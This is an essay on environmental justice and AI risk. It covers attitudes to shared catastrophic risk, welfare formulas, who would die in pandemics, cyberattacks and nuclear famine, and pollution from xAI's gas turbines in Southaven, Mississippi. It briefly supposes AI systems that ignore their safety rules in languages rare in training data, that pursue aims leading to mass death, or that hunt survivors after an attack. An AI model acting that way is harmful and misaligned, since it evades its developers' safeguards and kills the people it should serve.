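More recent work doesn't settle the matter. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked students to choose, as impartial spectators, between risky distributions of life years for two groups. The students disliked both unequal chances and risk to the groups' health. Attema and colleagues contrast two earlier findings about shared fates. Most of Keller and Sarin's subjects would rather try to rescue miners in two places, with a 50% chance of losing them all, than certainly save those in one place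 chosen at random. By contrast, a representative survey in Spain, published in 2020, found that people were less averse to unequal health outcomes than to social risk.

These studies do not show that people are indifferent to extinction, since most of the choices involved fewer than 1,000 people and the rest of humanity was not at risk. Some of the apparent acceptance may also reflect a failure of imagination. Rheinberger and Treich discuss "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death makes less of an impression as the total grows. In one of Rheinberger's own studies, respondents said that planners should be held responsible for many small accidents but treated rare large ones as random acts. If people judged AI the same way, they would be most willing to excuse developers for the worst outcome.

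### What welfare formulas pick up

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to evaluate policies. Economists have also proposed social welfare functions, formulas that combine everyone's well-being into one score for ranking policies. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) work out which of these methods respond to unequal risks and which respond to catastrophe.

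| Method | What it adds up | Favours equal risks? | Averse to catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | The money value of each change to the person affected | Yes, between equally wealthy people | No |
| Plain utilitarian | Expected well-being | No | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Expected well-being, with extra weight for people with poor prospects | Yes, between equally wealthy people | No |
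| Ex post prioritarian | Actual well-being, with extra weight for people who end up badly off | No | No |
| Ex post transformed | A curved function of the total in each outcome | Yes, if the curve is convex and risks are independent | Yes, if the curve is concave |

The last row shows Keeney's conflict in another form. A curve can't be both strictly convex, which favours equal risks, and strictly concave, which favours avoiding catastrophe.

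Adler and colleagues illustrate the other rows with N people and N equally likely states of the world. Under one policy, exactly one person dies in each state. Under another, everyone dies in one state and nobody dies in the rest. If the first policy kills a different person in each state, the four methods in the upper rows rank the two policies equally. With eight billion people, these methods rank the certain death of one randomly chosen person equally with a one in eight billion chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, a 5% chance of extinction ranks equally with the certain death of 400 million randomly chosen people.

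400 million expected deaths would be reason enough to prohibit those two risks, even for someone indifferent between them. But the model also keeps the population at N in every outcome and leaves out anyone who might be born later. A utilitarian who counts future people will think extinction much worse than the loss of 400 million people.

So the objection to a uniform extinction risk has to rest on some value other than equity, which could be the expected number of deaths, the loss of future people or a noncomparative complaint. Catastrophe aversion is another candidate, but it is an awkward one for environmental justice. On the −d² scale, the best way to distribute 3/4 of an expected death between two people is to put all of it on one of them, because then they can never both die. This scores −0.75, compared with −1.03 for equal and independent risks. Applied to a dangerous plant, the same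 reasoning favours concentrating all the risk on one small community.

Some regulators avoid this by using two limits together. Rheinberger and Treich describe individual risk criteria, which cap any one person's chance of dying, and societal risk criteria, which cap how often accidents of a given size may happen. Suppose a regulator tolerates accidents that kill ten or more people once in 1,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, accidents that kill 100 or more may happen once in 10,000 years. A catastrophe-averse regulator would require them to be rarer still. For eight billion deaths, even the proportional rule would allow a chance of only about one in 800 billion per year.

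Nobody drew up such rules with extinction in mind, and Rheinberger and Treich complain that the rules lack a good theoretical basis. Applying them does correct a common error about small probabilities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines physicists' assurances that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. One upper bound on the chance was two in 100 million, which the paper compares to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Most people would ignore a personal risk that small. But with six billion people then alive, that bound implied 120 expected deaths, and the paper argues that a risk-averse person should want the expected number to be well below one.

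### People who differ in more than their exposure

The perfect score for extinction depends on the assumption that society is homogeneous, meaning that the only relevant difference between people is how exposed they are. Gajdos and colleagues state this assumption openly, and most of this literature shares it. Keeney likewise compared people's risks only when other things, such as the benefits they receive, were equal.

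Differences in age are enough to make the assumption false. With a 5% chance of imminent death, a child with 75 years ahead loses an expected 3.75 years of life, while someone with eight years ahead loses about five months. The expected loss in years from extinction is therefore unequal even though everyone has the same chance of dying. This disparity is real, but it is a poor basis for a charge of injustice, since the older person also stands to lose everything they have left. It also doesn't vary with race, income or political power, the differences that concern environmental justice. Vulnerability does tend to vary with them, but it has no effect on who dies in an event that kills everyone.

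People also differ in how much risk they would accept and in whether they control it. Linnerooth-Buyer objects that Keeney's decision-maker cares only about the number of deaths, whereas real people care who controls the gamble. She distinguishes aversion to large death tolls from aversion to collective gambles in which individuals have little influence over the result. Someone driving a car and a passenger on a crowded plane may have the same chance of dying, but only the driver can slow down. Keeney's proof relies on expected-utility theory, which does not account for that difference, and Linnerooth-Buyer sees this as a reason to doubt the theory as a guide to such choices.

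*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) expects a few political leaders and heads of frontier developers to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. It suggests from their public appearances and careers that they have exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, and adds that competition may also push them to take the risk. Public appearances are weak evidence of anyone's attitude to extinction. But even if these leaders are as cautious as everyone else, no index of individual chances can show who makes the decision.

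The assumption also fails when people belong to groups that matter to them. *Equity considerations in public risks evaluation* (1989) identifies a concern for "dispersive equity", which Gajdos and colleagues explain as a preference for spreading risk across families or neighbourhoods instead of concentrating it in a few. Extinction wipes out every group, so it involves no inequality of this kind, but a catastrophe with survivors can. A disaster that kills exactly 80 million people, 1% of humanity, could kill one person in every hundred throughout the world, or it could strike one of a hundred equally large nations, chosen by lot, and kill everyone there. Each person's chance of dying is 1% in both cases, but only the second destroys a whole nation.

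## Unequal vulnerability when a catastrophe leaves survivors

Few real disasters give everyone the same chance of dying, as a lottery between nations would. An earthquake kills more people where buildings are weak, and an epidemic kills more where clinics have no oxygen. If some people survive an AI catastrophe, there will be groups to compare, as there were in Warren County, though it is less obvious which groups would suffer more.

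### How disaster researchers break down risk

Disaster researchers treat risk as a combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is the source of danger, such as a virus. People are exposed if the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms the people it reaches and how hard it is for them to recover. A deadly virus that stays in a freezer causes no disaster, and neither does a virus that infects everyone but makes nobody ill.

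Jones (2023), in *Beyond ‘Error and Terror’*, gives the example of the California wildfires of 2018–2020, when private firefighters protected the homes of very rich people while prison inmates made up part of the public force. Wealth made the rich households less vulnerable to the fires without changing the hazard itself. Jones thinks research on global catastrophes has concentrated too much on "error and terror", the mistakes and malice of individuals who might cause one. Exposure and vulnerability depend on institutions such as health services and housing markets, so studying only those individuals leaves out many of the reasons some people die and others survive.

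The campaign against malaria shows that a plan that considers only the hazard can fail in vulnerable regions. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the World Health Organization began a global eradication programme in 1955 and used much the same plan everywhere. The programme succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where weak public health systems still had to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication. In 2021 malaria was the fourth largest cause of death in Africa and was not among the top five on any other continent.

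### A pandemic, a cyberattack and a war

Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it. Who was exposed first would depend largely on air travel, so early exposure would probably be high in rich, well-connected cities, as it was in Milan and New York with COVID-19. Later, people who could work from home would be less exposed. Vulnerability would depend heavily on medical care. Ireri and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization considers 4.45 necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity.

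Past pandemics mostly suggest that poorer people would be more vulnerable. In the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, death rates differed more than thirtyfold between countries and were generally higher in poorer populations. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. But COVID-19 mainly killed old people, so countries with young populations had some protection. The 1918 virus killed many young adults, and an engineered one might too. If a disease were almost always fatal and had no treatment, good hospitals would save few people, and survival would depend mainly on avoiding infection.

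A cyberattack on infrastructure could reverse the order of vulnerability, at least at first. An attacker can switch off far more in a city whose water, payments and hospitals all run on networked computers than in a village with a hand pump. Ireri and colleagues nevertheless consider African infrastructure especially at risk, because essential services are already strained and depend closely on one another, so one failure can spread. They note that fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time.

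That figure supports both views. People who live with power cuts learn to manage without power, but a hospital already short of staff and electricity has nothing in reserve. A rich city would plausibly lose more than a poor one in the first week and recover sooner, though this is highly speculative because nobody has observed an attack on this scale.

In a war, people's exposure depends mostly on where they live. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, point out that Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts involving states over the past 40 years. Africa also had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues expect AI to give small forces weapons that aim and fly themselves, and to make cyberattacks easier to carry out and harder to trace.

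Abungu and colleagues dispute the objection that armed groups in poor countries will lack the expertise and computing power to use such weapons. They reply that outside powers already supply arms to these wars, and cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have done so in Sudan. Groups can also adapt commercial drones or buy from smugglers. Tombe and Kilungu, in *Priorities for Africa*, likewise argue that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms to peace and security and has little influence over how they are governed. In a nuclear war between great powers, by contrast, most of the first targets would be in richer countries.

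### How the mix of outcomes changes the answer

The earlier comparison of people with and without good shelter also applies to rich and poor groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a separate 8% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 30% of a poor group and 5% of a rich one. A member of the poor group then has a 4.4% chance of dying, about 1.8 times the 2.4% chance for a member of the rich group.

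If e is the chance of extinction and c is the chance of a catastrophe with survivors, the ratio is (e + 0.30c) / (e + 0.05c). It is 6 when extinction is impossible and approaches 1 as extinction makes up more of the total risk. The table keeps the total chance of disaster at 10% and varies only extinction's share of it.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of catastrophe with survivors | Poor group's risk | Rich group's risk | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
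|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 8% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5% | 5% | 6.5% | 5.25% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 9% | 1% | 9.3% | 9.05% | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

Two people can therefore agree about how vulnerable each group is and still disagree about whether AI puts a disproportionate burden on the poor. Someone who expects a system beyond human control to kill everyone will find almost no disparity, while someone who worries mainly about engineered viruses will find a large one. The 2023 survey of AI researchers can't settle this disagreement because it didn't ask about the two outcomes separately.

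As in the shelter example, the ratio is a poor guide to safety policy. Removing the 2% chance of extinction would make everyone safer but raise the ratio from 1.8 to 6. The gap between the two risks would stay at 2 percentage points, or 20,000 additional expected deaths for every million people in the poor group, whatever the chance of extinction. A regulator looking for unequal burdens in AI risk would therefore do better to measure the gap.

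### Losses too small to count

A law or company policy has to define which disasters matter before anyone can compare burdens. Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses worth 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). They compare this percentage with the fixed sums that developers and American states use. The table's figures for New York come from the version of the RAISE Act that they cite.

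| Who sets the threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss | Loss as a share of a $10 billion GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 1,000% |
| California's SB-53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | More than 10% |
| New York's RAISE Act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | At least 10% |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of GDP | 5% |

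In a country with a GDP of $10 billion, a 5% loss is $500 million. That could mean a deep recession, but it is less than every fixed sum in the table. An AI-assisted attack that wrecked the country's ports and banks without killing anyone might not count as a catastrophe under either state's law. To reach the developers' threshold, the damage would have to be many times the country's annual GDP.

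Ireri and colleagues also compare what a $200 billion disaster would do to Kenya and to the UK. The loss would equal about 150% of Kenya's annual output and 6% of the UK's. Kenya has about $10 billion in foreign reserves and would probably need an international bailout lasting decades. The UK could spend its $175 billion of reserves and borrow the rest. Kenya is more vulnerable in the sense that it is less able to recover, so the same dollar loss would do far more damage there.

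A percentage also has drawbacks. The proposal is stricter than the state laws only for economies smaller than $20 billion. Five per cent of Kenya's GDP is $6.5 billion, so California's limit is stricter there, and 5% of Britain's is $180 billion. A rule that counted any loss above either the fixed sum or the percentage would avoid the drawbacks of both.

A community can also be ruined without much effect on national figures. Warren County could lose its entire economy without the United States losing anything close to 5% of its GDP. And Ireri and colleagues count only sudden harms, so a thousand deaths spread over a decade would fall outside their definition. They exclude slow harms because these need different methods of assessment, but much of the pollution that environmental justice groups fight causes harm slowly.

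### Existing weaknesses in the Global South

Abungu and colleagues consider future AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years of 2024. They describe six ways it could harm the Global South, and these involve different kinds of harm. The Global South is a group of more than 130 mostly poorer countries, from which they exclude China.

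| What AI could do | Weakness it would meet | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Take over work that rich countries now send abroad | Economies built on low-cost labour and exports | Ordinary |
| Make armed conflict more destructive | Frequent wars | Catastrophe with survivors |
| Help governments watch, censor and attack opponents | Weak courts, regulators and civil society | Ordinary, or a catastrophe if the regime becomes permanent |
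| Manipulate users | High trust in technology and less schooling | Ordinary |
| Spread Western norms through its answers | Cultures with little presence in the training data | Ordinary |
| Pursue aims that lead to mass death | None specific to these countries | Catastrophe with survivors or extinction |

The case about war is fairly strong, because the conflicts and the foreign arms supplies already exist. The case about manipulation is weaker. One of the surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite found high trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Excluding China, that leaves three countries to represent more than 130. Trust might also lead people to adopt useful tools sooner.

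The sixth route doesn't depend on any local weakness, and couldn't in the case of extinction. Abungu and colleagues still call mass deaths in the Global South particularly unjust if they come from technology that rich countries built mainly for their own benefit. Their complaint is about who creates the danger, so it would hold even if people in rich countries died at the same rate.

Ireri and colleagues asked whether AI can become misaligned in ways specific to Africa and concluded that it mostly does not, because developers everywhere train models with the same mathematical methods and basic designs. They expect the differences between African and Western data to reveal faults that a model already has. For example, a model might behave well in English but ignore its safety rules in a language that was rare in its training data.

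This argument is plausible, but it is theoretical and does not come from tests on deployed systems. It is also compatible with an unequal burden. If developers test their models mostly under Western conditions, a fault that could appear anywhere may first appear in an African clinic, where patients would be harmed before the fault was known.

### Who would starve after a nuclear war

Some of the most detailed estimates of who would die in a global catastrophe come from models of nuclear war. These estimates apply directly to AI risk if automated systems help start such a war. Brian Toon, who has worked on these models, says in CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) that warning times are becoming so short that AI could decide whether to fight.

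In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled five wars between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States with its allies. They estimated how much sunlight-blocking soot burning cities would release, then used climate, crop and fishery models to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year. They assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could and that the rest would starve. The table shows the percentage of people who would starve in selected countries if farmers kept their livestock.

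| Country | Smallest war, no food trade | Smallest war, trade continues | Largest war, no food trade | Largest war, trade continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0 | 0 | over 99 | over 99 |
| Japan | 60 | 0 | 98 | 96 |
| Saudi Arabia | 70 | 0 | 85 | 32 |
| Egypt | 11 | 0 | 87 | 79 |
| Nigeria | 0 | 0 | 67 | 62 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 62 | 63 |
| Argentina | 0 | 0 | 3 | 52 |
| Australia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

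The poor do not always suffer most here. After the largest war, crops fail most completely in the cold north, and a larger share of Germans than Nigerians starve. After the smallest war, how a country fares depends almost entirely on trade. Japan and Saudi Arabia can normally buy the food they don't grow, but not if other countries refuse to sell it.

The model assumes that trade either stops or continues, but the reality would probably be somewhere in between. If exporters sold less and prices rose, Japan could outbid Egypt, and poor importing countries would go hungry first. The table can't show this effect, which an environmental justice advocate would most want to know about. It also doesn't show unequal access to food within a country, because the model assumes that each government feeds as many people as possible.

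Some results for individual countries are hard to believe. After the largest simulated war, the Gambia's output of the main crops and fish rises by 843%, and nobody starves in Haiti. The broad pattern by latitude and import dependence is more trustworthy than any one country's result.

Researchers also disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The subtitle of *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds the most uncertainty in the fires, their emissions, and how people would behave afterwards. With less soot, the results for the largest war would look more like those for the smallest, and import dependence would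 matter more than latitude.

Industrial wealth could help in ways that the famine model leaves out. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether the United States could make food without outdoor crops before its stores ran out. The country has more stored food per person than most, and varied industries that might keep working without trade. Xia and colleagues, who don't include such foods, estimate that 98% of Americans would starve after the largest war they model if trade stops.

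A pandemic or a cyberattack would not cause the same crop losses, since neither blocks sunlight, but the lesson about trade might still apply. Closed ports or failed payment systems could leave rich countries that rely on imports short of food within months, although a country with large stores and working farms would have time to adapt.

Even if the northern countries did suffer most, Nigeria would have a serious complaint, because about 108 million Nigerians would starve as a result of a war between other countries, fought with weapons that Nigeria doesn't have. The war would harm the countries that fought it, as in Beck's boomerang effect, but it would also harm a great many people in countries that took no part. Comparing death rates alone would make Nigeria look favoured.

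### Islands as refuges

Remote islands with good farmland look like the best places to survive. New Zealand is one, but its safety also depends on what it decides to do about food trade and livestock. It had 4.4 million people in the data that Xia and colleagues used. After the largest war they modeled, none of them starve if the country stops trading food and keeps its livestock. About 2 million starve if it goes on exporting, and about 3 million if it stops trading but slaughters its animals in the first year.

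*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at which crops New Zealand could grow in a nuclear winter. It assumes that all trade ends, including trade with Australia, and ignores food waiting for export because those stocks would soon run out. An end to trade would also cut off imported fuel, machinery and medicines, so people might not have enough to eat even if the calculated crops supply enough calories.

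The 1918 influenza pandemic is a closer parallel for an engineered pandemic. A ship from Auckland brought the disease to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. Nearby American Samoa kept ships out and had no deaths from it. The two populations had much in common, so quarantine most likely explains the difference. But an engineered virus that spread for weeks before causing symptoms might reach an island before anyone knew to close the harbour.

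Isolation would offer much less protection from an AI system trying to kill everyone than from other dangers, because the system could keep looking for survivors after its first attack. Against other dangers, a refuge might prevent extinction, but the survivors would mostly be people who happened to live there or could afford to get there in time, much as Malm and Hornborg expected of lifeboats in a warming world. That would be unequal, but getting rid of the refuge would not help anyone left outside it. It would be fairer to decide in advance how many refugees an island could feed and how to choose them.

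## Local harms from building and running AI

Estimates of who would die in an AI catastrophe depend on long chains of assumptions. The harms of building and running AI are easier to assess because they are already happening, mostly in particular places. People who live beside a mine or power plant are exposed to its harms, while other people get most of what it produces. Environmental justice standards apply to these harms without change.

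### From the mine to the scrapyard

| Stage | Burden | Who mostly bears it | Who mostly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Toxic waste, damaged land and water | People near mines, many of them in poorer countries | Mining and electronics companies, buyers of hardware |
| Chip making | Heavy use of water and hazardous chemicals | Factory workers, people who share the water supply | Chip makers, AI developers |
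| Data centres | Air pollution, noise, water use, higher electricity bills | Neighbours of the data centres and of the power plants that supply them | AI companies and their users, local governments that collect the taxes |
| Data labelling | Low pay, distress from violent or abusive material | Contract workers, many of them in poorer countries | AI developers and their users |
| Electronic waste | Toxic metals, smoke from burning cables | Informal recyclers and their neighbours | Owners who get rid of old equipment cheaply |

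Electronics use about 35% of the available tin and 15% of the silver, according to *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025), though AI hardware accounts for only part of that. Mining causes damage in rich countries as well as poor ones. One of the paper's examples is Silver Peak in the Nevada desert, where mining has left a pit of mud containing toxic substances.

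Chip factories can compete with their neighbours for water. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government stopped irrigation on large areas of farmland and compensated the farmers, while the chip factories kept running. Those factories also made chips for phones and cars, so AI accounted for only part of their water use.

Data labelling harms the workers who do it. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The eighth of the 1991 Principles of Environmental Justice, on safe workplaces, covers this harm too.

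The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor* reports 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, less than a quarter of which was confirmed as properly recycled. AI servers are still a small part of that waste.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) argue that AI continues an older pattern in which rich countries take materials and labour from poorer ones. They cite an estimate that low- and middle-income countries lost $242 trillion in this way between 1990 and 2015. The figure covers the whole world economy, so it doesn't measure what AI costs those countries. Sahebi and Formosa also accept that some of the harms they describe are not specific to AI. That hardly weakens the complaint, because a miner whose water is poisoned has the same grievance whether the metal goes into a chip or a car battery.

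Sahebi and Formosa judge these harms using the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that a life of dignity requires, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires everyone to reach a minimum level of each. Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI makes several of those minimums harder to reach. They also object to how AI rules are made, because the United States, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, China write rules that in practice bind other countries that had little say in them.

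*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) likewise finds that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few well-resourced actors receive the benefits. The paper relies on a literature review and six interviews, which can show where the burdens fall but not how large the disparities are. Looking closely at one place helps to establish their size.

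### Gas turbines for Colossus

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, and recent news reports often call it SpaceXAI. In 2024 it built a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, near a neighbourhood that formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War. The neighbourhood, Boxtown, is 90% Black and has a median household income of $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. An oil refinery and a steel mill were there before Colossus, as Oil & Gas Watch's *Wave of Gas Plants for Data Centers Threatens Communities with Pollution* records.

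A second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets its power from gas turbines a few minutes away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need an air permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines that summer, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In January 2026 it acknowledged having 27. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) revealed emails between regulators and the company's consultants that put the number at 59, at least 57 of them in Southaven.

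xAI also plans a permanent power plant on the same site, and the two sets of turbines are easy to confuse.

| | Temporary turbines | Permanent turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 69 by the end of July 2026 | 41 |
| Air permit | None; the state treats them as exempt | State permit granted on 10 March 2026 |
| Legal challenge | Clean Air Act lawsuit, April 2026 | Appeal against the permit, April 2026 |
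| Position in late 2026 | Lawsuit going ahead; company has agreed to remove them | Fact-finding under way on 10 November |

### Who breathes the pollution

Published estimates of the temporary turbines' emissions differ mainly because they cover different numbers of turbines. The lawsuit estimates that 27 turbines emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that Reuters calculated close to 2,500 tons for 30 turbines, assuming they ran continuously at 80% of capacity. By October, Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) put the whole plant's emissions at more than 5,000 tons. Earthjustice is one of the two legal organisations representing the plaintiffs, but its figure is about what 60 turbines would emit at Reuters'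 rate. All three figures are potential emissions, and nobody has published measurements from the exhaust stacks.

Federal permitting starts at 100 tons a year. At Reuters' rate, one turbine emits about 83 tons, so two exceed the threshold. The need for a federal permit can therefore depend on whether regulators assess the turbines individually or as a single plant, though neighbours are exposed to the combined emissions in both cases.

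Comparing the people exposed with the wider population, which was hard to do for extinction, is simple here. On the Mississippi side, about 46% of people within five miles of the turbines are Black, compared with 33% of the county. On the Tennessee side, the figures are about 94% and 52%. Estimated asthma rates are above the county level in 27 of the 28 census tracts within that radius. The turbines are too new to have caused that difference, but it means many of the people exposed were already vulnerable.

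A five-mile circle is a crude measure of exposure because it makes no distinction between a house five miles from the plant and the homes half a mile away that Earthjustice describes in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. A more precise modelling study of the 41 permanent turbines estimates $30–44 million a year in health damage, including early deaths, asthma and heart attacks, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The largest increases in fine particles would be in Southaven and Horn Lake in Mississippi and in Whitehaven and Westwood across the border. The law centre commissioned the study and also represents the plaintiffs.

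xAI disputes that anyone is in danger. Its representative Brent Mayo told the permit board that the permit for the permanent turbines "goes above and beyond what is required by law", as the Mississippi Free Press reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit requires pollution controls, and regulators agreed that emissions modelling showed the plant could meet air quality standards. A company statement in Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* adds that "not a single person around our facilities" will breathe unhealthy levels of pollution.

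The study and the company could both be right about the law. Researchers have found no safe level of fine particles, so air that meets a legal standard can still make some people ill. But the company's assurance is about the permanent turbines, which must have pollution controls, so it does little to answer complaints about dozens of temporary turbines running without a permit.

### Permits and lawsuits

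Residents had little influence on the permit. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February to oppose the plant. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that the board approved it unanimously three weeks later, in a vote held on an election day in Jackson, nearly three hours away. People in Memphis, who breathe much of the pollution, had no standing in Mississippi's permit process. One Southaven resident, Krystal Polk, told Floodlight for *'A different set of rules'* that she learned of the project when black fences went up across the street. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* reports that when homeowners complained about the noise, the mayor advised them to "consider selling".

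In April the NAACP, the US civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that curbing the turbines could threaten national security because Grok, xAI's chatbot, supports US military operations. It also asked the court to dismiss the case. On 19 October the court refused but let the department join the case, Earthjustice reported. By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the lawsuit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

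On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the case, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. xAI had argued that it relied on the state regulator's view. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its view, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt from the permit rules as "mobile sources". Her ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't settle what xAI must do or pay.

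SpaceXAI had already agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It expects the work to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). The NAACP and two local groups are challenging the permit for the permanent turbines, and on 10 November officials were still looking into the plant's environmental impact (Yepez, 2026, *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI*).

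Racial disparity is central to the public argument about Southaven, but the lawsuit doesn't depend on it, because the Clean Air Act would require the same permit if everyone nearby were rich and white. The plaintiffs can object to a danger without showing that somebody else is safer, and the same is true of people who want a limit on the risk of extinction.

### Health costs and opposition elsewhere

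In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han and colleagues estimated the health costs of air pollution from all US data centres. They added up emissions from backup generators, from the power plants that supply the data centres and from chip making. They then used a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate how the pollution spreads between counties, how much illness and death it causes, and what that costs in dollars. In the first version, they projected that the total could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030, and in a later revision they moved that date to 2028. The cost per household could be 200 times as high in the worst-affected communities as in the least affected.

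The total depends on forecasts of electricity demand and on the dollar value the model assigns to each early death. The 200-fold figure is a comparison of extremes, and county averages can hide large differences between neighbourhoods. Still, much of the pollution comes from power plants, which may be far from the data centres they supply. A data centre can therefore harm the health of people who get none of its jobs or tax revenue.

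There is less evidence on whether companies usually put data centres near disadvantaged people. Nost and Hampton studied 550 US data centres and found that the areas within a mile of them were disproportionately communities of colour, with pollution above the national average. Their sample covered about a tenth of the country's data centres, so the Center for Health Journalism warns against generalising from it.

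Opposition to data centres is widespread. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The count doesn't sort the towns by income, but opposition across so many places is unlikely to be confined to poor ones.

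The burdens may still be unevenly spread. If towns that can organise a vote keep data centres out, developers may look for places with less power to refuse. Residents of South Memphis could not have voted on the Southaven plant, because it is in another state.

### Criteria for environmentally just AI

Van Uffelen and colleagues don't think environmental damage alone makes an AI system morally wrong. Cars also pollute, and few people conclude that nobody should drive. To separate acceptable from unacceptable damage, the researchers propose three sets of principles, based on the environmental justice movement's demands for fair distribution, recognition and a say in decisions.

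Fair distribution can mean several things. Strict equality would require everyone to bear the same pollution. John Rawls's difference principle would allow inequality only if it made the worst-off people as well off as possible, so xAI would have to show that places like Boxtown do better with the turbines than under any other arrangement. Under a sufficiency principle, everyone would have to have enough, such as air clean enough to breathe safely, and inequality above that level would matter less. xAI's defence of its permit comes closest to this principle.

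The other two demands concern who decides and whose interests the decision-makers take seriously. Van Uffelen and colleagues leave open whether a fair procedure needs a majority vote, a consensus or something else, and how much say people across a border should have. The procedure in Southaven falls short under almost any answer, since people in Memphis had no formal say. Recognition also covers the assumptions behind a decision, such as the idea that residents who dislike the noise can move.

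A risk of extinction that everyone shares equally would also be unjust under a sufficiency principle, which requires that each person be safe enough. It would also violate the minimum levels in the capabilities approach, since life is the first capability on Nussbaum's list.

### Counting local and catastrophic burdens together

The turbines in Southaven power computers that support Grok. The project pollutes the air around Memphis and, if frontier AI is dangerous, also adds to everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe. This is a reason to assess the two burdens together. Environmental justice groups have long asked regulators to consider cumulative impact, meaning all the pollution that reaches a community, instead of looking at each permit alone. People in Boxtown live near a refinery, a steel mill and a data centre, and on this view an assessment of their burdens should also include the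 danger from the AI that the data centre produces.

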